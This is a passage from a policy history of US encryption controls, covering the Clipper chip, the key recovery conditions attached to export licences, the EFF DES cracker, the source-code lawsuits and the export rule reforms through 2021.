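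These papers are strong evidence that the three agencies thought a voluntary scheme would fail. They are much weaker evidence that the White House planned a mandate, because the Council had asked for options and nothing in the briefing shows that Clinton accepted this one. Censors also blacked out much of the text. A mandate passed by Congress would have openly extended the control rather than repurposed it. But the public had less information, because it was told the scheme was voluntary while the agencies' contrary advice stayed secret.

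### The case for Clipper

Most Americans in 1994 had almost no protection on their telephone calls. A Clipper telephone would have protected them from eavesdropping by criminals, business rivals and probably foreign spies, while leaving the police with the same lawful wiretap access they already had. The split keys were also harder to misuse than a normal wiretap, which needs no outside custodian.

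The usual objection was that criminals would not buy a telephone the government could open. Officials had a good answer, which was that encrypted calls require compatible equipment at both ends, and even a terrorist has to talk to banks and suppliers. If large government orders made escrowed telephones cheap and common, most criminals would use them because everyone else did. Many people whom the police catch already know that police can tap telephones, so the system could have been worth having even if careful criminals avoided it.

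This argument depended on Clipper becoming the normal choice in an open market. The February 1993 briefing shows that the FBI and NSA doubted this would happen, or at least doubted that it would be enough.

The danger they described also took longer to arrive than they expected. Looking back in 2011, Blaze cited the latest federal wiretap report, which showed that police had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and that it had never kept them from the evidence. He thought investigators had adapted by getting the readable text or the keys from the computers at either end. The report is an imperfect test, since it omits wiretaps that police never attempted because they expected encryption.

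### Why few people bought it

Keeping the Skipjack cipher secret protected the escrow but made the product hard to sell. Because software is easy to copy and change, Skipjack had to stay inside a special chip, just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software at almost no extra cost. The government let only a small panel of civilian experts examine the cipher. NIST declared that it had no trapdoors or known weaknesses, but 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to a secret algorithm. NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the scheme had failed.

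Nearly all the industry groups and individuals who commented on the proposed standard opposed it, but this overstates the breadth of the opposition because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of the 298 comments by email. A *Time*/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994 is better evidence of public opinion. Two-thirds thought the privacy of calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps, and 80 per cent opposed the chip after the pollsters told them about it. Officials did little to win over the public. They said at the February 1994 briefing that they would publish no report explaining their choices, because the issue was so complex that they had been unable to write one.

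AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system, and the Justice Department was its only large customer. The standard was voluntary for federal agencies, and one told NIST it would not support the standard because replacing its equipment would cost too much. Companies had little reason to pay for a feature that served only the police. They also had to trust that nobody would break into the database of unit keys. Cryptographers later developed this concern into a general argument against giving third parties access to keys.

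Permission to export the chip was worth little, since foreign customers would have been buying a telephone whose calls American agencies could decrypt. Officials at the briefing would not comment on how other governments would view it. Berman (1994), in *EFF's Jerry Berman testimony*, told a House committee that more than 80 of some 260 foreign encryption products were already stronger than anything American companies could normally export. The EFF opposed the scheme, and many foreign products were poor, but foreign buyers could get strong encryption without accepting an American escrow agent. Frankel and Yung pointed out that an international system would need escrow agents acceptable to countries that distrusted one another.

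In its February 1994 statement, the White House promised to work with industry on a replacement that would handle escrow in software, without a special chip. By 1996 the Clipper chip had no market. A National Research Council committee advised the government that year against aggressively promoting key escrow but thought some pilot projects worthwhile, Tech Monitor reported. NIST did not withdraw the standard until 19 October 2015. Nvidia has cited the chip as a precedent in arguing against built-in controls on AI chips.

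## Export licences used to obtain key recovery, 1995 to 1998

The Clipper chip failed partly because few customers wanted a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt. But software companies wanted permission to sell encryption stronger than 40 bits abroad, and only the government could grant it. From 1995, officials offered that permission in return for key recovery, meaning any built-in way for a third party to get the key or the readable text. The licensing power came from laws meant to protect foreign intelligence and foreign policy, but the FBI, which argued hardest for key recovery, wanted it mainly for domestic investigations.

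### The first offer and the Lotus deal

In August 1995 the administration offered to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved agent held copies of the keys. According to a later notice in the Federal Register (1996), officials drafted criteria for the products and the key holders. The State Department would then move qualifying products to the Commerce Department's list case by case. A government that could obtain every key would not need to limit key length, so officials may have expected some users to defeat the escrow, or wanted to read some messages without asking an agent.

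Lotus, which IBM had bought in 1995, negotiated a different arrangement for its Notes program. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996) describes the design. The export version of Notes Release 4 encrypted each document with a new random 64-bit key. It then encrypted 24 bits of that key with a public key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the document. Only the holder of the matching private key could recover the 24 bits.

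An eavesdropper without that private key had to search 2⁶⁴ possible keys, about 18 billion billion. The American government could use the private key to recover 24 bits, leaving 2⁴⁰ possible keys to search, which was 16.8 million times less work. Kaufman wrote only that the private key belonged to the US government, but EE Times' *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996) identified the agency as the NSA.

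Lotus had to stop users from deleting the attached field, the same problem that Clipper's designers had faced. The receiving program could not decrypt the field, but it had the document's key and the government's public key, so it could recompute the field and refuse to decrypt the document if the result differed from what had arrived. The random padding used to make the field had to be sent encrypted, because an attacker who knew it could have tried all 2²⁴ values for the hidden bits, found the right one and then needed only the 40-bit search. Kaufman conceded that someone who altered the software at both ends could remove the field.

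The deal fitted the original purpose of the export control quite well. NSA still needed a 40-bit search to read foreign customers' documents, those customers were better protected against everyone else, and the North American version did not change. The deal also made one private key very valuable, since a thief who got it would have needed only a 40-bit search to read any document from the export version. Ray Ozzie, the developer of Notes, called the arrangement a short-term solution and said "We were desperate enough" to negotiate it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

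### Executive Order 13026

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept only encryption designed or adapted for military use on the munitions list. Companies had wanted this transfer for years, partly because Commerce's rules made officials consider foreign equivalents and let exporters go to court.

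However, Clinton (1996) removed both advantages for encryption in Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*. He declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that nobody could examine the question in public or in court without revealing classified information. The secretary of commerce could still consider foreign products but did not have to. Clinton also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption licences.

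One clause of the order allowed "appropriate controls" to include measures promoting strong encryption and "the development of a key recovery management infrastructure". In a memorandum issued the same day, The White House (1996) justified keeping exports under control by citing foreign policy, national security and the danger that international criminal organisations using encryption posed to Americans "here and abroad". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that the plan would set up worldwide government surveillance without privacy safeguards.

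### The two-year bargain

The Commerce office then in charge of licensing, the Bureau of Export Administration, wrote the detailed terms, which took effect on 30 December 1996. Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out four main routes:

| Product | Terms of export |
|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit RC2 or RC4 | One review, in seven working days |
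| Encryption of up to 56 bits without key recovery | Six months at a time until the end of 1998, in return for a plan to build or sell key recovery |
| Encryption with key recovery | One review, then export to all but seven countries |
| Anything else | Case by case |

The second route worked in steps:

1. The company submitted its 56-bit product for review, with a letter from senior management. The letter had to give milestones for adding key recovery to its products and for finding an agent to hold the keys.
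2. The Bureau decided within 15 days. If it approved, the company could export the product for six months.
3. Every six months the company reported its progress, and the Bureau renewed the permission only if the company was meeting its milestones.
4. The arrangement ended on 31 December 1998. After that the company could support its existing customers and sell them modest extra quantities, but could not sign up new ones on the same terms.

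A company could strengthen its application by showing that it took part in government pilot projects or sat on NIST's advisory committee for key management.

The Bureau also required that a key recovery product's encryption not work until officials with legal authority could recover the key without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Each message had to include the identity of the agent who could unlock it. Agents had to hand over keys within two hours of a government request and keep the request secret. A company could act as its own agent if the staff who held the keys were independent enough of the rest of the company.

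In practice, Commerce, Justice and NSA shared control of licensing. Commerce issued the approvals, Justice had a vote, and NSA played a less visible part. Companies using the slower mass-market route had to send a copy of their application to an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at a post office box in Annapolis Junction, Maryland, close to NSA's headquarters. RSA Data Security kept the advantage it had gained in 1992 because the quick route still required its ciphers. The Bureau also printed the company's telephone number in the regulations.

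### Why the bargain repurposed the control

A company's promise to build a key recovery product later did not make its current 56-bit program, which lacked key recovery, any easier for NSA to read. The promise therefore did nothing to reduce any threat the program posed to foreign intelligence, and if the program posed no threat, the government had no intelligence reason to restrict it. Requiring the promise makes sense only as a way to change what companies would sell in future, including to Americans. The Bureau had no power over domestic sales, but most companies preferred to make one product for every market, as they had under the 40-bit limit.

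The Bureau's criteria described access by government agencies "under proper legal authority", through key recovery agents who answered formal requests. This is how police work, but a spy agency would hardly want to ask a German company for the keys to that company's messages. Key recovery could plausibly have helped intelligence eventually, because a worldwide system would have covered foreigners' messages.

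The executive branch was open about its purpose. Clinton named key recovery in the order, and the Bureau referred repeatedly to law enforcement. Of those who had adopted the controls, the president had approved the new use but Congress had not. The Export Administration Act had lapsed in August 1994, so the rules rested on the president's emergency powers. The Bureau also skipped the usual public comment before the rule took effect, on the ground that it concerned military and foreign affairs, although it invited comments afterwards. Officials thus relied on the foreign purpose to avoid a procedure that would have let Americans object beforehand to a system meant partly for their own police.

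### The police case and the push for domestic rules

Louis Freeh, who had succeeded Sessions as FBI director, openly distinguished the two aims in his July 1997 statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said that export controls existed "primarily to protect national security and foreign policy interests", while police were more worried about strong encryption spreading inside the United States.

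Freeh's figures were small but rising. Encryption had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-authorised interceptions in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Over three years, computer-related cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 per cent of cases with electronically stored evidence. He also said that the Russian intelligence service had told Aldrich Ames, a convicted spy, to encrypt his files, that a terrorist arrested in Manila had encrypted files about a plot to blow up eleven American airliners, and that a drug trafficker had used a telephone encryption device to defeat a wiretap.

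These figures show a growing problem but not how much harm it did. The computer cases include files protected only by a password, and Freeh did not say in how many of them investigators failed to get the evidence. His better argument was that the market would never supply the access that wiretaps required, and that unreadable systems would already be widespread by the time the figures became alarming. Companies would want key recovery for stored files, because employees lose keys and leave, but nobody needs to recover the key to a finished telephone call.

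A note circulated with Freeh's *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety* (1996) reports that he told a senator at that hearing that "we would look at mandatory controls" if voluntary key escrow failed, and that he would ask for import controls if foreign products flooded the country. After the July 1997 hearing, Lash (1997), in *FBI wants domestic crypto keys*, reported that Freeh had made domestic use a higher priority than exports. Later that month the Office of the Attorney General (1997) urged members of Congress to reject bills that would free encryption from controls, arguing that they would make lawful interception impossible.

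The sponsors of one of those bills, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act (SAFE), wanted to protect Americans' right to use and sell encryption and to relax export controls. On 11 September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee replaced the bill's text by voice vote, according to the committee's *Intelligence Committee Offers Alternative Encryption Legislation to Address Security Concerns* (1997).

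The House Intelligence Committee's version of the *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997) would have made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to sell an encryption product after 31 January 2000 unless authorised people could get the readable text immediately. Manufacturers and importers would have had to ensure that police with a court order could decrypt products made for the American market without the user's knowledge. The attorney general would have written the technical criteria. Americans could still have used any encryption they liked, including products they already owned, but shops could not have sold them new products without the access feature. The committee also defined "national security" to include the country's economic interests, which would have made it hard to show that a control was being used for another purpose.

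If Congress had passed this version, it would have extended the control by open vote. Instead, the House Commerce Committee rejected a similar requirement later that month, and SAFE never reached a vote of the full House. The FBI therefore had to keep relying on export licences to get what Congress would not require by law.

### Two expert reviews

By then a National Research Council committee had considered the classified case for controls and, in a report of May 1996, advised against most of this policy. Most members had security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss the report by saying that the committee had not seen the secret evidence. The committee accepted that encryption would hurt police and intelligence work, but concluded that the benefits of wide use outweighed the harm. It wanted no law against making, selling or using any kind of encryption inside the United States,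 and thought the public could debate the policy properly without classified information. It proposed helping police with money and research for new technical skills instead.

The committee recommended loosening export controls gradually. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit DES products easily, and stronger ones to trusted foreign customers that agreed to provide readable text in response to a lawful request. Seven months later the administration allowed 56-bit exports, but only by companies that promised key recovery. The committee had thought the government should not promote key escrow aggressively because it had been tried too little on a large scale.

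In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze and Diffie, examined whether anyone could build key recovery safely on the terms that police wanted, leaving aside whether government access was desirable (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They argued that any system that met the requirements, whatever its design, had to give a third party secret access to messages and keep some very sensitive key, or collection of keys, safe for years.

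The first drawback of key recovery is that it weakens security for users who never come under investigation. In a well-designed telephone system, both ends destroy the key when a call finishes, and nobody can decrypt a recording of it later. Key recovery removes this property, called forward secrecy, because someone has to keep the means of decrypting the call in case police ask. Users also cannot notice misuse, since the system has to conceal every release of a key from its owner.

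Key recovery also makes theft more damaging, because a thief who breaks into a recovery agent may be able to read the messages of everyone whose keys it holds, not just one person's. The required label on each message would show the thief which agent to attack. Splitting each key between two agents reduces the danger, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and police still have to reassemble the whole key somewhere. An agent's employee could also sell keys, and a government could use its access to help its own country's companies.

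Abelson and colleagues noted that the United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. For each request, a key recovery agent would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then recover the right key, send it securely and keep a record, all within two hours. Electronic identification would not make the identity check secure, because a thief who obtained an officer's signing key could use it to request other people's keys. They expected thousands of products and agents, and hundreds of billions of session keys, and put the total cost at potentially many billions of dollars.

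The cost figure is a guess, which the group more or less acknowledged when it wrote that nobody had worked out the economics. The group also could not cite a real break-in at a recovery agent, since no system of this size existed. Blaze's discovery about the Clipper checksum was the best evidence available, because NSA had designed that system and still left a flaw in it. The Bureau had anticipated some of the risks by requiring access controls, audit records and safeguards against a single dishonest employee. But an agent's staff could qualify with a clean criminal record, no history of breaching financial trust and a good credit check, which seems a low standard for people guarding the keys of whole companies.

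Freeh and the cryptographers agreed that users had almost no reason to want key recovery for messages in transit. Freeh concluded that the government had to intervene, while Abelson and colleagues concluded that everyone would pay for a feature that served only investigators and made users less secure. Which conclusion is right depends on how often police would need the access and how often thieves would get it, and in 1997 nobody had good figures for either.

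### The machine that broke 56 bits

Officials defended the 56-bit limit partly by saying that DES was still very hard to break. At a House hearing in June 1997, Freeh asked William Crowell, NSA's deputy director, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break a message. Crowell replied, "64 bits, 7,000 years", according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998). His answer implies a computer testing about 84 million keys a second, which is believable for a general-purpose machine, but such machines were an expensive way to break DES.

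The EFF built a machine that did nothing else. It contained about 1,500 custom chips controlled by an ordinary personal computer. The chips discarded nearly all the wrong keys, and the computer checked the few that remained. The budget was about $210,000, of which $80,000 went on design and testing and $130,000 on materials. In July 1998 it found the key in a public contest after 56 hours. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, lists the searches that came before and after:

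| Date | Key | Who searched | Time | Average keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 200 people | 32 hours | 4.5 million |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | Ian Goldberg, on Berkeley's computers | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
| 1997 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers with up to 14,000 computers a day | About 90 days | 4.8 billion |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | distributed.net volunteers | 39 days | 19 billion |
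| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | EFF's machine | 56 hours | 88.8 billion |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | EFF's machine with distributed.net | 22 hours | 199 billion |

EFF's machine tested 88,803,604,509 keys a second and was somewhat lucky, finding the answer after trying a quarter of the possible keys. DES has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 million billion, possible keys, so the machine would have needed 9.4 days to try them all and 4.7 days on average to find the right one. At the same speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds, and trying every 64-bit key would take 6.6 years. With the $3 million in Freeh's question, trying every 64-bit key would take about five and a half months, since twice the money buys roughly twice the speed.

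By these figures, a foreign company with such a machine would have needed years to break the encryption in an export version of Lotus Notes, while an American agency with the same machine would have needed at most 12 seconds.

EFF presented the result as proof that officials had misled the public about DES. Few cryptographers were surprised, because Diffie and Hellman had published a design for a $20 million machine in 1977 and Michael Wiener had published a much cheaper one in 1993. EFF thought paper designs had failed to change the debate and wanted a machine whose existence nobody could deny. It published the plans as a printed book because the 1996 rule exempted printed source code but not the same code on a disk or website.

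The machine weakened the claim that 56-bit encryption was safe for commercial use more than it weakened NSA's case for keeping the limit. An agency sorting through millions of messages cannot spend days on each one, so 56-bit encryption would still have hampered mass interception. Police usually want to read a few particular messages, so a machine at that price was a real alternative to key recovery when a suspect used DES. It would not have helped with 128-bit PGP, which the FBI was also encountering.

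### The allies and the Wassenaar terms

The bargain could not work for long if only American companies had to offer key recovery, because foreign customers would buy elsewhere. Clinton therefore sent a special envoy, David Aaron, to persuade other governments to adopt the policy. Britain consulted the public in 1997 on licensing "trusted third parties" to hold keys, but few other governments followed. In March 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines that allowed governments to provide for lawful access but did not recommend it. In October the European Commission warned that restrictions on encryption could stop law-abiding people from protecting themselves without keeping it from criminals.

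The last test came in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to CoCom, in which 33 governments agreed on common export lists and each issued its own licences. In Vienna in December 1998, the members removed controls on encryption of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products of up to 64 bits. As the United States had wanted, they placed mass-market software with longer keys, which the common rules had exempted, under control for two years, though each government could still approve as many exports as it liked. But they refused to give products with key recovery any special treatment. On 31 December, the day the two-year bargain expired, the Bureau published a new interim rule, *Encryption Items* (1998).

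## How the encryption controls were relaxed, 1995 to 2000, and what was kept

The interim rule of 31 December 1998 relaxed the controls, as Vice President Al Gore had announced that September. Companies could now export 56-bit products without a licence or a promise of key recovery, and sell stronger encryption abroad for uses such as banking and health records. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped the limits on key length for nearly all products. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) credits the change to a coalition of companies, privacy groups and technical experts. Others credit leaks, lawsuits, or intelligence agencies deciding that they could manage without the controls.

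### Programs that had already left the country

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong email encryption. People posted it only on American sites, but foreigners could download it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years for possibly exporting munitions illegally. It closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had exported anything.

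John Gilmore, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in 1994 that there was a continuum from a book about cryptography to a machine that does nothing but encrypt, and that nobody knew where along it the right to export ended. "The government benefits from leaving this line fuzzy," he said, because people who had the right to export were afraid to use it.

In February 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several strong ciphers. The department said in March that he could. He then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and in May the department ruled that the disk was a munition. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), Karn mocks the distinction because foreigners could type in the code from the book.

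PGP's publishers used the same gap by printing the program's source code in books, which anyone could legally send abroad. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a new version and rebuilt the working software from it.

There was some logic to treating paper and disks differently. In the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a 1998 brief against Karn, government lawyers argued that a computer can convert source code on a disk into a working program within seconds. Code on paper must first be typed or scanned, and both methods introduce errors. Even a small obstacle could be useful to an agency that wanted delay more than a complete ban. But only one person abroad had to overcome it, because everyone else could copy the result.

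Leaks do not explain the timing well. PGP was abroad by the early 1990s, but the controls lasted until 2000. NSA's main worry was the big American software companies, which could not leak their products without losing their right to export. The leaks mainly weakened the public case for the rule, since careful criminals already had strong encryption while most ordinary customers did not.

### Three lawsuits without a final ruling

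Karn and two other Americans sued, arguing that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. If so, requiring an export licence to publish code was a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking), which American courts seldom allow.

Karn lost in the trial court in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that the munitions law barred him from reviewing how the State Department had classified the disk, and he rejected the constitutional claims. While Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, under a law that did not bar review. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question. Karn applied to Commerce, which ruled in August that the disk was also under its controls. The government then argued that the classification was still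 a policy judgement that no court could review. Karn agreed to have the case dismissed after the 2000 rule made his code exportable, and wrote that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes".

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 so that he could publish Snuffle, his own encryption method, on paper and online. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes the rulings that followed. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code was speech. That December she found the State Department's licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked procedural safeguards. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules and ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss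 or publish his program. She suspended the order two weeks later so that the government could appeal.

On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that the rules "operate as a prepublication licensing scheme". According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel also held that courts could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products. The ruling therefore threatened the government's controls on commercial software as well as academic work, in the circuit where Microsoft and Netscape had their headquarters.

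The panel's ruling lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges, and on 30 September Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, granted it and withdrew the panel's opinion, which therefore binds nobody, even in the western states. The larger group never heard the case, because the government changed its rules in January 2000 and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel in April. People have often cited the panel's opinion as though it were law. In June 2000 Karn counted it as one of two appellate holdings in his favour. Bernstein's lawyers were still quoting it two years later, when the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002) said that it "no longer exists".

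Peter Junger won the appellate holding that did survive. He taught law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted his course website to include encryption programs he had written, to show students how computers work. In 1997 Commerce told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The trial court ruled against him because it found that encryption source code was not expressive enough to count as protected speech.

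In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and concluded that the First Amendment protected it. The court did not find the licensing rules unconstitutional. Because code also does things, the government may regulate it, but must show that the harms are real and that the rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The judges thought national security could meet that test but found that the record did not settle whether it did, so they sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules.

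The three cases therefore left no national ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code. Lawyers still disagree about whether Junger's holding extends to model weights.

It is unclear whether the lawsuits caused the relaxation. The government changed the rules twice while a court was considering them, in November 1996 and in January 2000. The Justice Department denied that the 1996 rules were a response to Judge Patel, noting that Clinton's order came three weeks before she struck down the old ones. But she had already held in April that code was speech. Clinton's order also stated that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value, which looks like an argument written for the lawsuits.

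The same reasoning works less well for 2000. Officials relaxed the limits on commercial products as well as published source code, though exempting the code alone could have ended the lawsuits. The lawsuits probably explain why the new rule treated published code so generously, but they do much less to explain why Microsoft could now sell 128-bit encryption abroad.

### Foreign products and the House majority

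The decision to free commercial products came at the end of a busy summer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 1999 | Ninth Circuit panel rules for Bernstein |
| June 1999 | George Washington University researchers publish a survey of foreign encryption products |
| 21 June 1999 | Justice Department asks for a rehearing |
| August 1999 | A presidential advisory group recommends allowing exports of 128-bit mass-market products |
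| 16 September 1999 | White House announces an end to nearly all limits on retail encryption |
| 30 September 1999 | Ninth Circuit withdraws the Bernstein opinion |
| 14 January 2000 | New Commerce Department rule takes effect |

The university's Cyberspace Policy Institute counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. It also found more than 500 foreign companies that made or distributed such products, in nearly 70 countries. The researchers judged that foreign products were, on average, about as good as American ones. The National Research Council had judged foreign products less favorably in 1996, so either the products had improved or the two groups had looked at different ones.

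The count of foreign encryption products mattered politically because it helped American companies argue that the rule cost them sales without keeping encryption from anybody. It did not show how many people used the products, and it had no legal force, since Clinton's 1996 order let officials ignore foreign availability when deciding on encryption exports. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, projected in 1998 that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The estimate was rough, but even the lower figure was large enough to interest members of Congress.

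The SAFE bill eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, 40 more than a majority but 32 fewer than needed to override a veto. Senator Conrad Burns promoted a similar bill in his chamber. The administration had reason to expect that, if it did nothing, Congress might eventually take away some of its licensing power.

In August 1999 the president's advisory subcommittee on encryption recommended raising the limit for mass-market products to 128 bits, by then the standard for online commerce. It told the government to accept "market realities" and warned that officials could not control mass-market products once they had allowed exports to even a few sectors. That was a fair criticism of the 1998 concessions, because a bank's customers use ordinary browsers, and a government that allows strong encryption for banks soon has to decide whether to allow it in everyone else's software.

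Lobbying explains the timing and breadth of the change better than the leaks or the lawsuits. It was largely public, since companies worked with civil liberties groups through organisations such as Americans for Computer Privacy and testified before Congress. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is good evidence that industry acted deliberately, but only weak evidence that it moved policy away from the public interest. The National Research Council's committee had already recommended loosening the controls in 1996.

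### Whether the agencies let go

Some people suspect that intelligence and police agencies gave up the controls because they no longer needed them. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024), a keynote address to a security conference, argues that companies were by then collecting so much customer data that agencies could simply ask for it. Whittaker, the president of Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, draws on research by Karina Rider to say that companies made this argument to the government during the 1990s. She also points to a secret NSA programme for getting at commercial data and weakening encryption, which she dates to 2000, but she says she has "no hard proof" that the agencies reasoned this way.

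But the New York Times wrote at the time that the White House had acted against "pressure from the Justice Department, the F.B.I. and intelligence agencies". Three months before the announcement, the Justice Department was still fighting in court to keep the controls. The agencies probably would not have tried so hard to keep the controls if they had been content to lose them, though agencies do sometimes defend a power out of habit or to get something in exchange for it.

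The NSA programme's start date of 2000 does not settle the matter either. The agency could have started it after it had already found another way in, or because it had just lost a policy fight and needed a substitute. Determining which would require internal papers from the summer of 1999, like those EPIC obtained about Clipper.

A more modest version of this explanation has better evidence. NSA lost the power to stop most exports, but the new rule gave it regular information about what companies were exporting.

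### What the January 2000 rule allowed

The new rule left encryption on the Commerce Department's control list, and worked mainly by widening licence exceptions. A licence exception is a standing permission, so an exporter who meets its conditions does not have to apply for a licence each time. The main terms were:

| What the exporter sends abroad | Terms from January 2000 |
|---|---|
| Source code anyone can download | No licence and no review, but an email notice by the time of posting |
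| Retail products of any key length | One government review, then sale to almost any customer |
| Other commercial products | One review, then sale to private customers, with a licence usually needed for foreign governments |
| Anything sent to countries the US lists as sponsors of terrorism | Still forbidden |

For the review, a company sent Commerce a classification request describing its product in technical detail, with a copy to NSA, and officials decided which category the product belonged to. Companies also had to report some of their sales afterwards. For the first time since 1954, an American company could plan to sell strong encryption to the general public abroad without expecting officials to ask for a weaker version.

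Someone who published source code online had to email the Commerce Department and copy the NSA, giving the web address or attaching the code. Posting the code did not break the ban on exports to terrorism-listed countries, even though people there might download it. The rule ended the earlier uncertainty about PGP.

In 2002 the Justice Department told Judge Patel that the purpose of the notice was to give the government some warning of "what encryption it may encounter" while gathering foreign intelligence. Officials had nearly the same reason for controlling encryption in 1954, whereas the key recovery conditions mainly served domestic police. In this respect the 2000 rule moved the control back towards its original purpose.

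Bernstein thought the notice requirement was still unconstitutional, and filed a new complaint in January 2002. His lawyers had objected that nobody had to notify NSA before printing the same code on paper. He also argued that the rules prevented him from working with foreign colleagues at conferences, where he might not find a telephone line to email the notice. Government lawyers replied that the rules did not apply to discussion at open conferences. They added that, of the programs he complained about, the four they had been able to examine did not need an encryption licence.

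At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer promised that it would not enforce the rules against cryptographers working together at conferences, and would treat assembly language, which is very close to what the machine runs, as source code. Bernstein's press release, circulated on a mailing list in McCullagh (2002), *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*, correctly predicted that the judge would rely on these promises. In 2003 she ended the case, holding that Bernstein lacked standing because he had not shown an injury that would entitle him to sue. So nobody has obtained a final ruling on the notice requirement, and part of the protection Bernstein won was a lawyer's assurances about how officials would read their own rules.

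### Later reforms and today's duties

The Commerce Department has cut the remaining requirements several times. In October 2000 it allowed the export of the machine-readable version of published code on the same terms as the source. In June 2002 it stopped distinguishing between free code and published code whose owner charged royalties for commercial use. In 2010 it replaced the review of many ordinary products with a system in which companies registered, classified the products themselves and sent in a list each year. It dropped the registration requirement in 2016.

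The latest large change came in March 2021. People who publish source code no longer have to send the email unless the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means a secret or proprietary method that no recognised standards body has adopted. Most mass-market products also no longer have to be included in the annual list.

Makers of certain chips, programming toolkits, high-capacity network equipment and tools for breaking into encrypted devices still have to submit a classification request and wait 30 days before exporting under the licence exception. Some of them must also report their sales twice a year. Copies of the requests and reports still go to NSA. Exporting the most sensitive products to many foreign governments still requires a licence, as does exporting nearly anything to countries under embargo.

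These duties are a small burden for large companies, which employ people who know the rules. A small company has to work through complicated rules to learn that it usually only has to send the government a spreadsheet. Commerce still issues the decisions, and NSA is still among the first to learn about an unusual cipher.

### The power that Congress never limited

Congress held hearings on encryption throughout the 1990s but passed none of the bills that would have limited the government's power over it. The executive branch made every change, from the 1992 quick route to the 2021 reform, by rewriting its own regulations or the orders behind them. A later administration could restore the licences in the same way, without a vote in Congress. The Bureau skipped public comment in 1996, which suggests that a later administration might not need to hear objections first either.

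The legal basis of the rules also attracted little attention. The president had declared an emergency in August 2001 to keep the export regulations in force, and his successors renewed it every year, even after Congress passed a permanent export statute in 2018. In November 2024 the computer scientist Peter Gutmann came across that year's renewal and told a cryptography mailing list that there seemed to be a sudden new emergency around encryption. Stanley (2024), in *National crypto emergency*, explained that it was the 2001 emergency, extended for another year.

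Supporters of SAFE would have preferred a statute, because an administration cannot repeal one by itself. But legislation was risky, as they had learned in 1997 when the House Intelligence Committee rewrote their bill. The September 1999 announcement gave exporters almost everything they had asked for without that risk. Representative Bob Goodlatte, SAFE's main sponsor, called it a "tremendous victory", and the pressure for a law largely disappeared.

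The relaxation has nevertheless lasted more than 25 years. Banks, shops, hospitals and the government came to depend on strong commercial encryption, so an administration that tried to restrict it again would face opponents who barely existed in 1992. This dependence has protected encryption better than any court decision or statute, but a newer technology would not have the same protection until people had come to depend on it.

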